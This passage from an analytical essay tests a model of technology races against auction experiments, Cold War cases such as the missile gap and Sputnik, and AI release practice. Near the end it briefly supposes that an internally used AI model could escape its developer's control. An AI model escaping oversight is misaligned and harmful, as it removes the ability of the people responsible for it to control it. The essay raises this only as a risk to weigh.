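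The tie-breaking rule also affected the stronger bidders more than theory predicts. With a limit of 53 and a coin toss for ties, they bid 35.2 on average in the later rounds. When the weaker bidder won five ties out of six, the stronger bidders' average fell to 25.7, although theory predicted a small rise. People who expected to lose ties seem to have become discouraged instead of trying harder. In a technology race, a rule that favored one side when capabilities were equal might therefore restrain the other side more than equilibrium calculations suggest.

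Whether people see each other's bids also matters. Jian, Li and Liu (2025), in *Simultaneous versus sequential all-pay auctions*, compared auctions in which everybody bids at once with auctions in which later bidders see the earlier bids. In both their theory and their experiment, the top bid was higher when everybody bid at once. In the running example, the highest capability level is likewise lower when one player visibly stands aside, but the reasons differ because bidders in an auction don't risk a disaster.

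Letting players see a rival's move does not always prevent overbidding. In *An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests*, Fonseca (2025) found high levels of overbidding in both simultaneous and sequential contests, even though effort only improved a player's odds of winning.

### Missiles, satellites and the bomb

People bidding for a few euros are in a very different situation from governments building weapons, so historical races would be valuable evidence if they were easier to interpret. Emery-Xu and colleagues use several to illustrate how information and uncertainty affect risk.

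In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by declaring that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". By 1961, American officials had learned that the Soviets had only 4 such missiles, while the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this "missile gap" as a case in which a state took more risk because it wrongly thought it was behind.

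This explanation fits the dates badly, because nearly all of the American buildup, which passed 1,000 missiles by 1965, came after the United States had discovered the mistake. The case is also mostly about the number of missiles, whereas the model is about how safely a state develops a new technology. More missiles may have meant more danger, but their number doesn't show that American engineers cut corners.

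Sputnik better supports the idea that close rivals speed up when they learn how close they are. Before the Soviet Union launched this first satellite in October 1957, the American government had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own program low priority. The launch revealed that the rivals were close, and President Eisenhower gave the American program new urgency. An American launch failed in December, and the first success followed in January 1958.

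Going first decided very little in the race to launch a satellite. The Soviet launch didn't stop the American attempt, and the failed American launch harmed mainly the American program. The first-shot rule would have applied only if the first satellite had let its owner prevent the second launch.

The atomic bomb is the case with the highest stakes. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending rose to 0.4 percent of national income by 1944, and the project carried out its first test despite fears that it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to rising decisiveness, because extra effort had become much more likely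 to produce a weapon.

But the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which raised the cost of losing at about the same time as the physics became clearer. One case isn't enough to separate the two causes. Fear of a German bomb did matter at the beginning. In 1947, Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. But that fear can't explain the whole course of the project, since Germany had surrendered two months before the test in July 1945.

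South Africa's bomb program, the last of these cases, ran from 1971 until around 1990 and secretly produced six weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that secrecy prevented a race because rivals didn't know how far behind they were. They may be right, but their explanation requires a neighbor that could have built a bomb and held back only because it didn't know it was behind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues selected all these cases because they illustrate the model, so the number that fit is weak evidence of how often the model is right. A fair test would select technology races without regard to the model and record how safety changed as each side learned about the other. Testing the first-shot rule would also require cases in which both sides deployed at about the same time and the stronger version could have stopped the weaker, and none of these cases meets that description.

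### Does the strongest AI system go first?

AI companies compete with systems of different power at the same time, but they don't always release their strongest one. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Sam Altman said the company didn't plan to release a model with that level of ability for many months, and it released GPT-5 in August instead.

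If deployment means public release, a developer may not deploy its strongest system. We can't tell from one case how often leaders hold back while weaker rivals release, and the delay may have had as much to do with cost as with caution. The case also doesn't contradict the first-shot rule, because the rule ranks only the versions that players choose to deploy. A leader can hold back its best version and deploy a safer one.

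In the running example, the leader gives up this restraint once the laggard gambles. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows for something similar. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safety requirements, but it must first check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The policy shows that OpenAI has considered the problem, but not how it would act under pressure.

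Release dates may also be a poor guide to which system takes effect first. A model that a company uses only for its own research could still escape the company's control, or speed up the research so much that the company wins. In either case, the strongest system would take effect first without being released. Outsiders would have trouble checking this, and so would rivals, because a company can't easily tell whether its own hidden model is stronger than a rival's.

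No AI release has yet won the race outright or caused a disaster of the kind in these models, so each has been at most a stall. The order of attempts matters only when an attempt would have ended the race, so the central assumption remains untested. Open models give reason to doubt one part of it. Their developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a stronger rival that won the race later would need another way to stop those copies from doing harm.
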